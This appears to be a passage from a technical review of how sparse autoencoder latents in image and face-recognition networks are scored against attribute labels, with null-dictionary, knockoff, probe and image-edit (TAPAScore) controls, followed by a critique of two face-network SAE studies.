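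Reducing activations to yes or no discards their strength. Klotz and colleagues do this deliberately, because they don't want to credit a latent with separating two concepts if it fires weakly for one and strongly for the other. They also tried a matching method that uses the strengths. It performed about as well as FBMP on everyday scenes when dictionaries were small, but on birds its scores stayed close to those for an untrained SAE. Peng and colleagues compromise by choosing a firing threshold for each latent, so one that fires faintly on everybody and strongly on people in glasses would still match the glasses label.

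### How chance inflates the score

A latent that fires on every image has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share $p$ of images with the attribute. Its score is

$$F_1=\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

A latent that fires on every face has an F1 of 0.67 for an attribute that half of all faces have, 0.33 for one that 20% have, and 0.12 for eyeglasses, which about 6.5% of CelebA faces have. An F1 of 0.6 would therefore be impressive for eyeglasses but worthless for "mouth slightly open", which about half of the faces have. Latents that fire on everything should be rare in a sparse dictionary, but the procedure keeps the best match for each attribute, so one such latent is enough to set a minimum score for every attribute.

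Some latents will also match an attribute by chance, because a dictionary of 8,192 latents and a list of 40 attributes make 327,680 comparisons. Suppose 20 of 1,000 faces have a given attribute, and each latent fires on four faces drawn at random. About 92% of the latents will miss all 20 faces and score zero. But on average about 18 latents will fire on exactly two of them, which gives a precision of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.17. The best match would look like a weak but real detector, even though every latent fired at random.

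Matching scores can also be inflated in a way that more photographs won't fix. If a network represents glasses, the activation vectors of people in glasses will be somewhat closer together than those of people picked at random. A random direction will then partly separate people in glasses from the rest, and the more random directions there are, the better the best one will separate them. Klotz and colleagues measured this with untrained SAEs and found that matching scores rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, in both networks and both datasets they studied.

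### Held-out faces and null dictionaries

Luck is the easiest of these to remove, by choosing the latent or group on one part of the data and computing F1 on another. In the example above, the 18 lucky latents would mostly score zero on a fresh thousand faces. CelebA comes with a suitable split of 162,770 training, 19,867 validation and 19,962 test photographs, which *SEMASIA* (2026), a collection of network representations, preserves. With faces, no person should appear in both parts. CelebA has about 20 photographs of each celebrity, so a latent that responded to one singer who always wears glasses would otherwise match the glasses label in both.

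Held-out data does nothing about random directions that really do separate the groups a little, because they will do so on new faces too. This calls for a null dictionary. Klotz and colleagues apply the same matching procedure to an SAE with random weights and subtract its score:

$$\Delta\text{MATCHScore}=\text{MATCHScore}-F_{1,\text{rng}}.$$

The procedure has to be the same for both dictionaries because FBMP can combine latents, so it finds better accidental matches than one-to-one matching does. Subtracting the null score also removes some of the advantage of selecting the best latents after the fact, since the null dictionary's latents are selected the same way. This helps because the paper doesn't mention choosing and scoring latents on separate images. The correction works best if the null dictionary's latents fire about as often as the trained ones. If a trained SAE has a few latents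 that fire on most faces and the untrained one has none, subtraction won't remove the score those latents get just from firing often.

Random dictionaries are a useful baseline for comparing directions as well as firing. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs from different random starts on a small network that does modular arithmetic, and measured how closely each direction in one dictionary matched its nearest counterpart in another. The average cosine similarity reached 0.73, 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. Random dictionaries must therefore have scored about 0.30, simply because each direction had many candidates to match. Reconstruction error stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but agreement between the dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 passes.

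Another control is to train the SAE on a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, did this with language models and found the latents about as interpretable as those from trained models, judged by an automated scoring method. Gerasimov and colleagues likewise got high scores from a randomly initialised GPT-2, even though the latents didn't reappear from one SAE training run to the next. For faces, this control would show how much of a glasses match comes from what the network has learned, and how much from glasses putting dark lines in the same part of every picture.

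### Knockoffs

Statisticians who screen thousands of genes for a link to a disease face the same problem of many comparisons. They sometimes use a method called knockoffs, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the candidates they select. Enkhbayar (2025) applied this method to SAE latents in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*

The method builds a fake copy of every latent, its knockoff. Knockoffs correlate with one another and with the other latents just as the originals do, but the labels play no part in making them. A classifier then learns to predict the label from originals and knockoffs together. If $\beta_j$ is the weight it gives to latent $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight it gives to the copy, the latent's statistic is

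$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|.$$

For a useless latent, the original and the copy are interchangeable, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values is therefore an estimate of how many useless latents have strongly positive ones. Write $N_+(t)$ for the number of latents whose statistic is at least $t$, and $N_-(t)$ for the number whose statistic is $-t$ or lower. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below $q$, one selects every latent with $W_j\ge\tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest of the observed sizes $|W_j|$ for which

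$$1+N_-(\tau)\le q\,N_+(\tau).$$

Enkhbayar applied this method to an SAE for Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The test covered only the 512 latents, out of the SAE's 32,768, with the highest average activation. With $q=0.1$, the method selected 129 of them.

The guarantee applies to the average over many repetitions, so more than 13 of these 129 could be false. It also depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the latents. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution, which only roughly approximates latents that are often exactly zero.

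The test also doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the latents carry no information about sentiment. A latent may miss the threshold because the sample is too small, or because it duplicates another latent that has already received the weight. Useless latents should produce some negative statistics by chance, which weakens Enkhbayar's reading of the most negative ones as a sign that those latents are misleading.

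The method needs more examples than latents, hence the cut from 32,768 latents to 512. This is a practical drawback for face labels, because keeping only the most active latents could easily throw out one for something as uncommon as glasses. Knockoffs also test only whether a latent helps to predict the label. With 200,000 photographs, a latent for grey hair might well pass the test for glasses while matching them poorly. Knockoffs can screen out accidental matches, but one still needs F1 to measure how good a match is.

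### The linear probe as a ceiling

A null dictionary gives the bottom of the scale. For the top, Klotz and colleagues train a linear probe for each attribute on the network's original activations, convert its output to yes or no, and score it the same way as the latents. A matching score of 0.50 is poor if the probe scores 0.90, but about as good as can be expected if the probe also scores 0.50.

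They call the probe an upper bound, and in practice it usually is, but a group of latents could beat it. For example, "sunglasses or clear lenses" is not a linear rule, so if the two kinds of glasses pushed the activations in quite different directions, two latents might capture the attribute better than any single linear boundary.

### Results on birds and everyday scenes

Klotz and colleagues used this scale on two sets of photographs, CUB and COCO. CUB labels 312 attributes of birds, such as bill shape and wing colour, and COCO labels which of 80 kinds of object are present in everyday scenes. They trained SAEs of four types and six dictionary sizes, from 128 to 4,096, on the outputs of two image networks, CLIP and DINOv2. All types except JumpReLU had 32 active latents per image.

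On CUB, every SAE stayed well below the linear probe. FBMP beat one-to-one matching for all four SAE types on both datasets, which shows that many attributes were spread over several latents. Scores on COCO were clearly higher. The team's explanation is that a giraffe and an umbrella are easier to tell apart than two patterns on a bird's breast.

A larger dictionary didn't always match better. For SAEs trained on CLIP, the scores above the null dictionary changed as follows:

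| SAE type | Birds (CUB) | Everyday scenes (COCO) |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Peak at 512 latents, then fall | Stay level or keep rising |
| Matryoshka | Peak at 256, then fall | Stay level or keep rising |
| TopK | Rise to 2,048, then drop | Rise, then level off |
| JumpReLU | Dip at 256, then rise to 4,096 | Rise, level off near 2,048 |

The drops on CUB may have more to do with that dataset than with large dictionaries in general. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka, the reconstruction error on unseen birds also grew with dictionary size, which suggests the SAEs had too few photographs to learn from. Scores may also have fallen because the average latent fires less often in a larger dictionary. With 32 active latents per image, it fires on a quarter of all images in a dictionary of 128, but on only 0.8% in a dictionary of 4,096. A latent that rare can't score above 0.08 on an attribute that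 20% of the images have. Some latents fire much more often than the average, but a larger dictionary has fewer of them. The same limit applies to the face dictionaries of Todorov and colleagues, where the average latent fires on 0.4% of faces and so could score at most about 0.11 for eyeglasses.

Scores also depended on the number of latents active per image. In TopK SAEs with 1,024 latents, CUB scores were best with 16 or 32 active latents and fell sharply above 32. COCO scores held steady up to 32 and then dropped.

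Looking at the images behind a match often explained a poor score. The latents matched to "orange upperparts" responded to orange birds, but in three of the four strongest images the orange was on the underside. A latent matched to "sports ball" seemed to respond to tennis in general, including one picture with no ball. None of the four strongest images for "purple underparts" showed a bird with them, probably because such birds were too rare in the training data for the SAE to learn them.

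### Which metrics notice an untrained dictionary

Klotz and colleagues also turned the null dictionary on the metrics themselves. If a metric measures interpretability, it should fall when an untrained SAE or random activations take the place of a trained SAE. Both versions of the matching score fell clearly. The score based on editing one attribute fell furthest, to nearly zero. Three older metrics did worse:

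- The MonoSemanticity score (MS) measures how similar the images are that activate a latent. It hardly changed on either dataset.
- The Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) trains a predictor to relate latents to attributes. It separated trained from untrained SAEs on COCO but not on CUB.
- CKNNA measures whether images that are neighbours in the original activations are still neighbours in the SAE's code. It fell for random activations, but gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones.

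The CKNNA result makes sense because projecting with random weights roughly preserves distances, so neighbours stay neighbours, whereas training for sparsity rearranges them. As Klotz and colleagues admit, the comparison slightly disadvantages MS and FMS, because these metrics rate single latents and the test averaged their scores over a whole dictionary.

### Dictionaries with a frozen half

An SAE with wholly random weights is an easy opponent. Korznikov and colleagues built harder ones by training SAEs in the usual way while holding one part at or near its random starting values. They made three versions:

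- In the frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change. The SAE can only learn when to use them.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction may move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
- In the frozen encoder, random weights determine what each latent responds to. The SAE learns only the firing threshold and the directions.

They compared these controls with fully trained SAEs on language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents per dictionary. In their main results, the controls scored level with the trained SAEs or slightly below, with 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing and 0.87 against 0.90 for explanation scores. Probing means predicting a concept, such as a person's profession, from the single most relevant latent, and guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing means swapping latent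 values so that the model's output places Paris in Japan, for example, but still gives French as the language Parisians speak.

The headline figures for probing and editing come from different controls. For BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 160 active latents, the full results were:

| Measure | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
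| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single control did as well as the fully trained SAEs on every test. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing, so saying the controls matched them would be too strong. But the controls came uncomfortably close. In one Gemma layer, every SAE's editing score was between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test barely distinguished them.

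How troubling this is depends on how random the controls really were. The soft-frozen decoder had more room to learn than its name suggests. Suppose that a direction starts out at a random vector $w$ perpendicular to a true feature $f$. It may then move to

$$d = 0.8\,w + 0.6\,f,$$

which satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions would typically have about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the directions have practically no chance of coming within 0.8 of a given feature, which is true but leaves room for a lot of partial alignment. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, under which the same sum allows at most about 0.31. Editing then fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and probing only from 0.66 to 0.64, so most of the performance survived with much less room to learn.

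The frozen encoder is the most relevant control for matching latents with labels, because F1 depends only on when a latent fires, and training can still change that in both versions of the frozen decoder. The frozen encoder's one-latent probing score of 0.64 was the lowest of the three controls, but it was still well over half of the way from guessing to the trained SAE's 0.72.

The closest thing to a reply is Chanin's audit of SAEBench, the benchmark suite that the probing and editing tests come from. Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The one-latent probing scores varied so much that a difference between two single runs can be trusted only if it is at least 0.035. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which makes smaller gaps detectable, but this gap wasn't significant in their own test either.

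A noisy test that fails to separate two dictionaries doesn't show that they are equally good, and it is also weak evidence that training has found real features. Chanin found that a newer version of the probing test, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, is more precise and can detect differences of 0.004 with a single latent. Testing the frozen controls with this version would give a fairer comparison. Noise is less of a problem for the explanation scores, where the trained SAE's lead of 0.03 is small but probably real, since it exceeds Chanin's threshold of 0.016.

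Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training all three controls on the same data as any new SAE and examining the gaps on each metric separately. Klotz and colleagues compared their SAEs only with untrained weights and random activations. Their matching scores dropped clearly with these controls, but we can't tell from that how a half-frozen SAE would have done on birds. A study of faces could run this comparison quickly, since an SAE on face templates trains in about twenty minutes.

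### Older scores for separated factors

The problem of comparing learned units with known properties is older than SAEs. Researchers who study disentanglement try to train networks in which each unit stands for one factor, such as hairstyle or face size, and they have several scores for how well this worked. Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024), in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, compare the common ones:

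- The Mutual Information Gap (MIG) measures how much each unit reveals about a factor, then takes the difference between the best unit and the runner-up.
- Separated Attribute Predictability (SAP) takes the same kind of difference, but uses how well each unit predicts the factor.
- DCI trains a model to predict each factor from all units and reports three numbers: whether each unit serves only one factor (disentanglement), whether each factor relies on only one unit (completeness), and how good the predictions are (informativeness).

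MIG and SAP give a dictionary a lower score when it splits an attribute across latents. Julka and colleagues note that MIG can fall to zero when two units share a factor. In the glasses example, latents A and B are almost equally informative about the label, so MIG is about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, while FBMP scores the pair at 0.93. The low MIG matters to someone who wants a single latent to act as a switch for glasses, but FBMP is the better guide to whether the SAE has captured glasses at all.

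Mutual information also doesn't distinguish positive from negative association. A latent that fires on exactly the faces without glasses predicts the label perfectly and would score well on MIG, but its F1 for glasses is zero. DCI handles splitting better because it measures how importance is distributed over all units, and its three scores distinguish a split attribute from a missing one. But its results depend on the choice of prediction model, and such models can overfit when there are few examples. This is a serious risk with 8,192 latents and an attribute that only a few hundred faces have.

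## Changing one attribute and watching the latents

A latent can match a label well because it tracks something that often occurs with the labelled attribute. Suppose 200 of 1,000 faces have beards, and a latent for older men fires on 180 faces, 130 of them bearded. Its F1 for "beard" is 0.68, and a real but imperfect beard latent could easily score the same. Held-out photographs won't expose the mistake, since older men will have more beards there too. A null dictionary won't expose it either, because the latent does track a real attribute. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), some of the latents that best predicted the labels of text datasets seemed unrelated to the labels' meaning.

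If we edit a photograph of an older man to remove his beard and change nothing else, a beard latent should stop firing and an older-man latent should keep firing. Unlike comparing men of the same age with and without beards, this test doesn't require labels for the correlates or enough photographs of every combination.

Edits of this kind have changed conclusions about face classifiers. Commercial gender classifiers made far more errors on dark-skinned women in a set of parliamentary portraits. But almost no light-skinned women in those portraits had short hair, so skin tone and hair length were correlated. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) generated 1,000 sets of eight faces that varied only in skin tone, hair length and gender. They tested two classifiers of their own, which showed the same pattern of errors on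 the portraits. On the generated faces, changing skin tone had no consistent effect on errors, but shortening a woman's hair increased them.

Edits should both remove and add an attribute. A latent for "older man with a beard" will stop activating when the beard is removed, just as a beard latent would. In *FaceMINT*, Rot et al. (2025) edited beards out of photographs, and a latent they had labelled "older men, beards" stopped activating, which fits either interpretation. Adding a beard to a photograph of a young man would distinguish the two.

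### Editing the picture or pushing the latent

Researchers can also change the latent itself. Todorov and colleagues added a latent's direction to a face template and decoded the result into a picture. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach et al. (2025) steered the output of LLaVA, a language model that takes images as input, by changing latents in CLIP's image encoder.

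Editing the picture tests the SAE's encoder, which determines when a latent fires. Pushing a latent tests the decoder, because it adds the latent's decoder direction $d_j$ regardless of whether the latent would normally fire. A latent can therefore pass one test and fail the other.

If a latent activates when an edit adds glasses to a picture, it responds to something the edit changed, but this doesn't show that the network uses the presence of glasses for anything. If increasing the latent's activation puts glasses on the decoded face, its direction carries information about glasses, but the latent may still activate on faces without them. The result also depends on the decoder. If it was trained on photographs in which beards correlate with age, it might add wrinkles when only the beard direction is changed.

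A label records which pictures have an attribute, so it is relevant to when a latent fires. Checking whether a latent matches a label therefore requires editing the picture.

### The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score

Klotz and colleagues turned this test into a number, the Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore). They first match latents to each attribute on ordinary labelled photographs, with one latent per attribute or a small group found by matching pursuit. Write $g_a(x)=1$ if at least one latent matched to attribute $a$ fires on picture $x$, and $g_a(x)=0$ otherwise. If an edit turns $x$ into $\hat{x}$ by adding attribute $a$ and removing attribute $b$, the responses are

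$$\delta_{\text{add}}=g_a(\hat{x})-g_a(x),\qquad \delta_{\text{rem}}=g_b(\hat{x})-g_b(x).$$

Each is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if nothing changes. Averaging over all pairs gives $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$, and the score is

$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

The minus sign is there because latents for a removed attribute ought to switch off, which makes $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ negative.

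An image editor adds glasses to ten invented portraits and removes them from ten others. For each set, the table shows how many of the ten faces each candidate latent fires on.

| | Adding: before | Adding: after | Removing: before | Removing: after | TAPAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses latents | 1 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Wrinkle latent | 3 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 0.1 |

For the glasses latents, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is $(8-1)/10=0.7$ and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is $(1-9)/10=-0.8$, so the score is 1.5. The wrinkle latent fires on seven of the ten people who wear glasses and three of the ten who don't, so it would match the label fairly well, but it hardly responds to the edits.

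The score depends only on the totals before and after the edit, so flips in opposite directions cancel. This probably explains why it drops to nearly zero for untrained SAEs. An edit shifts the network's activations a little and flips some random latents, but about as many switch on as off. A latent that fires on every picture also scores exactly zero, though it can get a respectable F1 for a common attribute.

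The score misses some responses. A latent whose activation falls from 5 to 0.1 counts as not responding, because it is still above zero. If one member of a group already fires for another reason, the score can't detect an addition for that group.

The maximum is 2 when edits both add and remove attributes, but 1 when they only remove them. This affects comparisons between the two datasets that Klotz and colleagues built, because one has both kinds of edit and the other has only removals.

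### Building the edited birds and scenes

For the first dataset, synCUB, Klotz and colleagues started from photographs of 33 bird species in CUB. Each edit replaces one attribute with another, such as a solid breast with a spotted one. They gave the image editor Flux2 the photograph to change and a second one showing the desired attribute, and prompted it to keep the bird's identity, its pose and the background.

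The second dataset, synCOCO, consists of everyday scenes from which the editor removed all objects of one kind. The team chose the kind with the fewest objects in the scene, and the largest one if there was a tie. They didn't try adding objects, because a car can't plausibly take the place of a table.

A classifier then checked each pair and flagged the pair if the classifier got the changed attribute wrong in either picture. The classifiers were mediocre, with an F1, pooled over all their decisions, of about 0.6 on original photographs and 0.42 on edited ones. They flagged 54% of the bird pairs and 72% of the scene pairs. Four of the researchers reviewed flagged pairs by hand, and for synCOCO they also reviewed every pair that passed.

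| | synCUB | synCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs generated | 3,063 | 9,000 |
| Pairs kept | 2,933 | 2,534 |
| Attributes or kinds of object | 43 | 79 |
| Rejected in blind review, flagged pairs | 20.7% | 41.3% |
| Rejected in blind review, unflagged pairs | 10.7% | 32.7% |

The last two rows come from a check in which the reviewers judged 150 flagged and 150 unflagged pairs from each dataset without knowing which were which. Since nobody had reviewed the unflagged bird pairs, Klotz and colleagues estimated that roughly 10% of the pairs remaining in synCUB were faulty. The true rate may be higher. The original review removed only 130 of about 1,650 flagged bird pairs, or 8%, while the blind review rejected a fifth of its flagged sample, so some of the flagged pairs that stayed in are probably faulty too. If 10% of the edits failed completely, even perfect latents could score only 1.8 out of 2.

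### Better matches that respond less

With CLIP as the network, the edit response changed with dictionary size as follows, for groups of up to three latents:

| SAE type | Birds (synCUB) | Everyday scenes (synCOCO) |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Closely follows the matching score | Rises until about 512–1,024 latents, then falls |
| Matryoshka | Closely follows the matching score | Rises to 2,048, then levels off |
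| TopK | Peaks early, then drops sharply | Rises until about 512–1,024, then falls |
| JumpReLU | Fluctuates around a stable level | Rises, then falls at 4,096 |

The conflict shows most clearly in the TopK SAEs for birds, where matching scores kept improving up to 2,048 latents while the edit response was already falling. On everyday scenes, both scores rose at first, then diverged for three of the four SAE types. Matryoshka held up best as dictionaries grew, but its edit scores were lower overall.

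Klotz and colleagues conclude that too large a dictionary makes an SAE less interpretable, and they recommend moderate sizes. Their results with DINOv2, the other network, support this less strongly. The TopK response to bird edits peaked at 256 to 512 latents but then fell less steeply, and Matryoshka did best at the largest sizes. On scenes the decline was mild.

Their summary also describes the two scores as positively correlated. This was true across the SAEs tested on birds, but on scenes the correlation was near zero for groups of latents and negative for single latents. A good matching score on scenes therefore did not indicate that an SAE would respond well to edits.

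It isn't clear why larger TopK dictionaries respond less. They may learn latents for particular species. A few latents for species with striped breasts would together match the label "striped breast" quite well, but they may not fire if an editor paints stripes on a bird of another species. The same could happen with faces if the latents that match "eyeglasses" were latents for several celebrities who always wear them. A TopK SAE also keeps only a fixed number of latents per picture, so if an edit strengthens other latents, the one for the edited attribute can be dropped.

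The edit response was highest with 32 active latents per picture on scenes and 16 on birds. Matching by activation strength instead of on-off firing gave lower edit scores at nearly every dictionary size, but TAPAScore counts only on-off changes, which favours on-off matching.

### Latents for attributes that nobody edited

TAPAScore measures only the latents for the edited attributes. If an edit to the breast also activated the latents for beak shape and wing colour, the score would not change. Klotz and colleagues therefore measured how often the latents matched to other attributes flipped in either direction. The average was 0.21 on birds and 0.12 on scenes, which they describe as low.

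A rate of 0.21 means that about one in five groups flipped although their attribute was supposed to stay the same. The SAE may not have caused all of these flips, since many groups share latents and the editor may have changed some of those attributes. The lower rate for scenes is also less reassuring than it looks, because a scene contains only a few of the 80 kinds of object. Most of the other groups should be inactive in both pictures, so they will count as stable without having had much chance to flip.

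### When the edit itself is at fault

Editing one attribute of an image may also change others. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that shortening the hair on generated faces also made the faces more masculine. They corrected this by moving only in directions that left the generator's other attributes, such as gender, unchanged. They also had five people rate every image for each attribute, and treated those ratings as the truth instead of the generator's settings. But they later realised that earrings, which nobody had recorded, might matter.

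Some attributes can't be changed separately. Leroy and colleagues give the example of age, since changing it can also change hair colour. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021) compared methods that alter a face until a classifier changes its prediction of whether the person is young. On average, the methods changed between 3.7 and 6.9 attributes. An edit may also cover a narrower range than its name suggests. When *SynFace* (2021) generated faces that varied only in expression, most were smiling.

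Edited pictures can also look unlike real photographs. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that editors such as InstructPix2Pix often left visible artefacts or failed to preserve the original identity. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) found, in tests on blond hair in CelebA, that one method reliably changed a classifier's answer but often did so by adding masks and textures that no longer belonged to a face. A latent might respond to these artefacts instead of the hair.

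Testing the same latents with both additions and removals offers some protection against editing artifacts. If traces of editing switch a latent on whether glasses are added or removed, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ rise by similar amounts, and subtracting one from the other cancels the effect. Removals alone don't allow this subtraction. In synCOCO, for example, a smudge where the umbrella used to be could switch off the umbrella latent, and this could be mistaken for a correct response to the removal.

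Human checks help with realism and identity, but they cost money. Balakrishnan and colleagues discarded faces that looked fake or had ambiguous attributes, keeping 5,713 of their 8,000 images. They collected about 520,000 ratings at 1.2 cents each, for a total of about $6,200. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) applied a similar method to recognition and also had people judge whether the two faces in a pair still looked like the same person. It used 48,000 pairs and 555,000 human judgements.

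Label errors can still affect this test, because researchers use the labels to choose which latents to test. If CelebA's "bald" label leads a researcher to a latent for receding hair, that latent may not respond when an editor removes all the hair. The score will then be low even if the dictionary has a perfect latent for baldness. Once the right latent is in the test, wrong labels no longer affect the score, because the edit determines what changed.

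### When the network ignores the edit

A latent may also stay silent because the face network has discarded the attribute. Leroy and colleagues offer a way to define this. Let $f$ be the network, $t$ the edit, $d$ the distance between templates and $\bar d$ the average distance between templates of the same person. The network is approximately invariant to the edit if

$$d\big(f(t(x)),f(x)\big)<\delta\,\bar d,$$

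where $\delta$ is a chosen fraction between 0 and 1. For the ArcFace network with an average distance of 0.29, setting $\delta=0.1$ would mean that the edit moves the template by less than 0.029.

If the edit barely moves the template, a latent's failure to respond is little evidence about the SAE. A large movement could still come from an unintended change. A linear probe for glasses is a more specific check. If the edit changes the probe's output but not the matched latent's activation, the problem is in the SAE or the matching.

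### Rendered faces

A rendering program can change one attribute of an image while keeping the others exactly the same. *Unsupervised Training for 3D Morphable Model Regression* (2018), for instance, generated faces from a three-dimensional model of face shape and skin texture and rendered them under varying poses and lighting. Such a program can turn the head by ten degrees without changing the shape of the nose or the position of the light.

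Rendering both pictures in a pair would eliminate unintended changes to the scene. It would also reduce the problem of artefacts, because both pictures would come from the same renderer, whereas editing a photograph leaves traces in only one picture of the pair. However, the face network may treat rendered faces differently from photographs, so a latent that works on one may not work on the other. Exact labels would solve the matching problem only if researchers also matched the latents on rendered faces, which would make it more important to test whether the latents transfer to photographs.

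Rendered faces would be most useful for graded attributes. A researcher could turn a head from left to right in steps of five degrees and plot the latent's activation at each angle, instead of only checking whether the latent flips. *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network* (2015) made a similar comparison with a different kind of autoencoder, trained on three-dimensional faces. That autoencoder's estimate of the head's left-right angle followed the true angle smoothly except for a break at 0°, where the face looks straight ahead. A test with one left-facing and one right-facing picture would have missed the break.

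No published study appears to have tested SAE latents on rendered faces, and the nearest work uses simpler images. Klotz and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark that uses collages of distinct objects to check whether an SAE has a latent for each object, but they consider its scenes too simple to test larger SAEs. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) uses images of cars, simple shapes and other objects with known viewpoint, colour and size, but it tests generative models trained to separate those factors rather than SAEs trained on an existing network.

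For pose and lighting, real photographs could serve much the same purpose as edited or rendered images. Two Multi-PIE pictures of the same person, taken under different flashes or by neighbouring cameras, form a nearly perfect single-attribute pair. Such pairs could also show whether a latent that responds to certain angles in rendered faces responds to the same angles in photographs.

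## What sparse autoencoders have found in face networks

Two studies, both led from the University of Ljubljana, have trained SAEs on the templates of face-recognition networks. Rot et al. and Todorov et al. report latents for glasses, baldness, baseball caps and infants, among other things. Neither study scored its latents against human attribute labels. The evidence for their interpretations comes from people looking at pictures, from edited photographs and from the judgements of other models. Studies of general image models such as CLIP have used human labels of faces, but mostly to reduce bias rather than to measure how well single latents match the labels.

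Both template studies used Glint360K, a collection of about 17 million photographs, but they made nearly opposite choices about sparsity:

| | Rot et al. | Todorov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Face-recognition networks | 2 | 4 |
| Latents per dictionary | 65,536 | 8,192 |
| Active latents per face | 200 to 941 | 32 on average |
| Cosine between template and reconstruction | Above 0.999 (TopK) | 0.77 to 0.83 |
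| Source of the latents' names | Two examiners | CLIP |

Near-perfect reconstruction is less impressive when an SAE uses many latents per face. With weights of either sign, any 512 independent directions can reproduce a template of 512 numbers exactly, and the SAE behind seven of the 16 latents that Rot et al. present uses 941 latents per face. The sparser dictionaries use 32 per face and leave out roughly 30 to 40% of a template's squared length, so an attribute that is missing from the dictionary may still be in the template.

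### Latents that people could name

Rot et al. studied AdaFace, a convolutional network, and SwinFace, a transformer, with four types of SAE. How often a latent fired largely determined whether they could interpret it. The rarest latents typically fired on 10 to 100 photographs, usually too few to show a pattern unless they were all of the same person. They mostly could not interpret latents that fired on more than a tenth of the collection, even from the photographs that activated those latents most.

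The team therefore sampled 200 latents per SAE from those in between, which fire on between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 photographs. They dropped latents that fired for only one person. Two examiners independently looked at up to 256 of the photographs that activated each latent most strongly, and a latent counted as interpretable if they agreed on its meaning. The team presents 16 such latents, eight from each network, and acknowledges that relatively few latents had an obvious meaning.

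If glasses are as common in Glint360K as in CelebA, a latent in this sampling range, which fires on at most 0.1% of photographs, would miss more than 98% of the photographs with glasses, and its F1 could not exceed about 0.03. So the "eyeglasses" latent is unlikely to detect glasses in general. It may respond to one style of frame, or to glasses on one kind of face.

To check their readings, Rot et al. asked 89 people to describe in their own words what the strongest photographs had in common. They then judged whether each description agreed with theirs. (A bindi is a mark worn on the forehead, mainly in South Asia.)

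| AdaFace latent | Agreed | SwinFace latent | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caricatures, comics | 99% | Mouth obstructed | 96% |
| Infants | 98% | Squinting | 25% |
| Older men, beards | 98% | Red cheeks | 19% |
| Bald white men | 98% | Large forehead | 17% |
| Young male Asians | 96% | | |
| Bindi | 89% | | |
| Overweight | 60% | | |

Most people agreed with all seven AdaFace readings but only one of the four SwinFace readings. Rot et al. describe every agreement rate as above chance, but it is unclear what chance would be when people can write anything. The scoring was also generous, since "They all look very young" counted as agreement with "infants".

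Another experiment pointed to the same difference between the networks. The team tried to generate a picture from scratch that would activate a latent as strongly as possible. This failed to produce a coherent picture for about 20% of the sampled AdaFace latents and about 75% of the SwinFace ones. Even the coherent pictures weren't always easy to interpret. Of the people who had recognised the bindi in the photographs, only 47% thought the generated picture showed the same thing.

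### What happened when the attribute was removed

For five of the latents, Rot et al. edited photographs to remove the attribute and compared the latent's activation before and after. They also measured how similar the two templates were.

| Edit | Image pairs | Activation before | Activation after | Cosine between templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove beard | 16 | 1.67 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Add hair to bald head | 16 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
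| Remove baseball cap | 16 | 1.52 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Remove glasses | 16 | 0.17 | 0.002 | 0.88 |
| Remove bindi | 62 | 1.73 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

The average activation fell from 1.12 to 0.08, although this average mixes SAEs whose activations have different scales. Four latents' activations fell almost to zero, while the bindi latent kept nearly a quarter of its activation.

These are large effects, but a rare latent is easy to switch off. A latent that fires on at most one photograph in 1,000 would probably also stop firing if the editor accidentally turned the face into somebody else's. The average similarities were all well above the networks' thresholds for accepting two photographs as the same person, so the edits didn't change the faces that much, but they did change the templates a lot. A useful control would be to remove the beard of a man in a baseball cap and check that the cap latent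 keeps firing. Rot et al. report no control of this kind.

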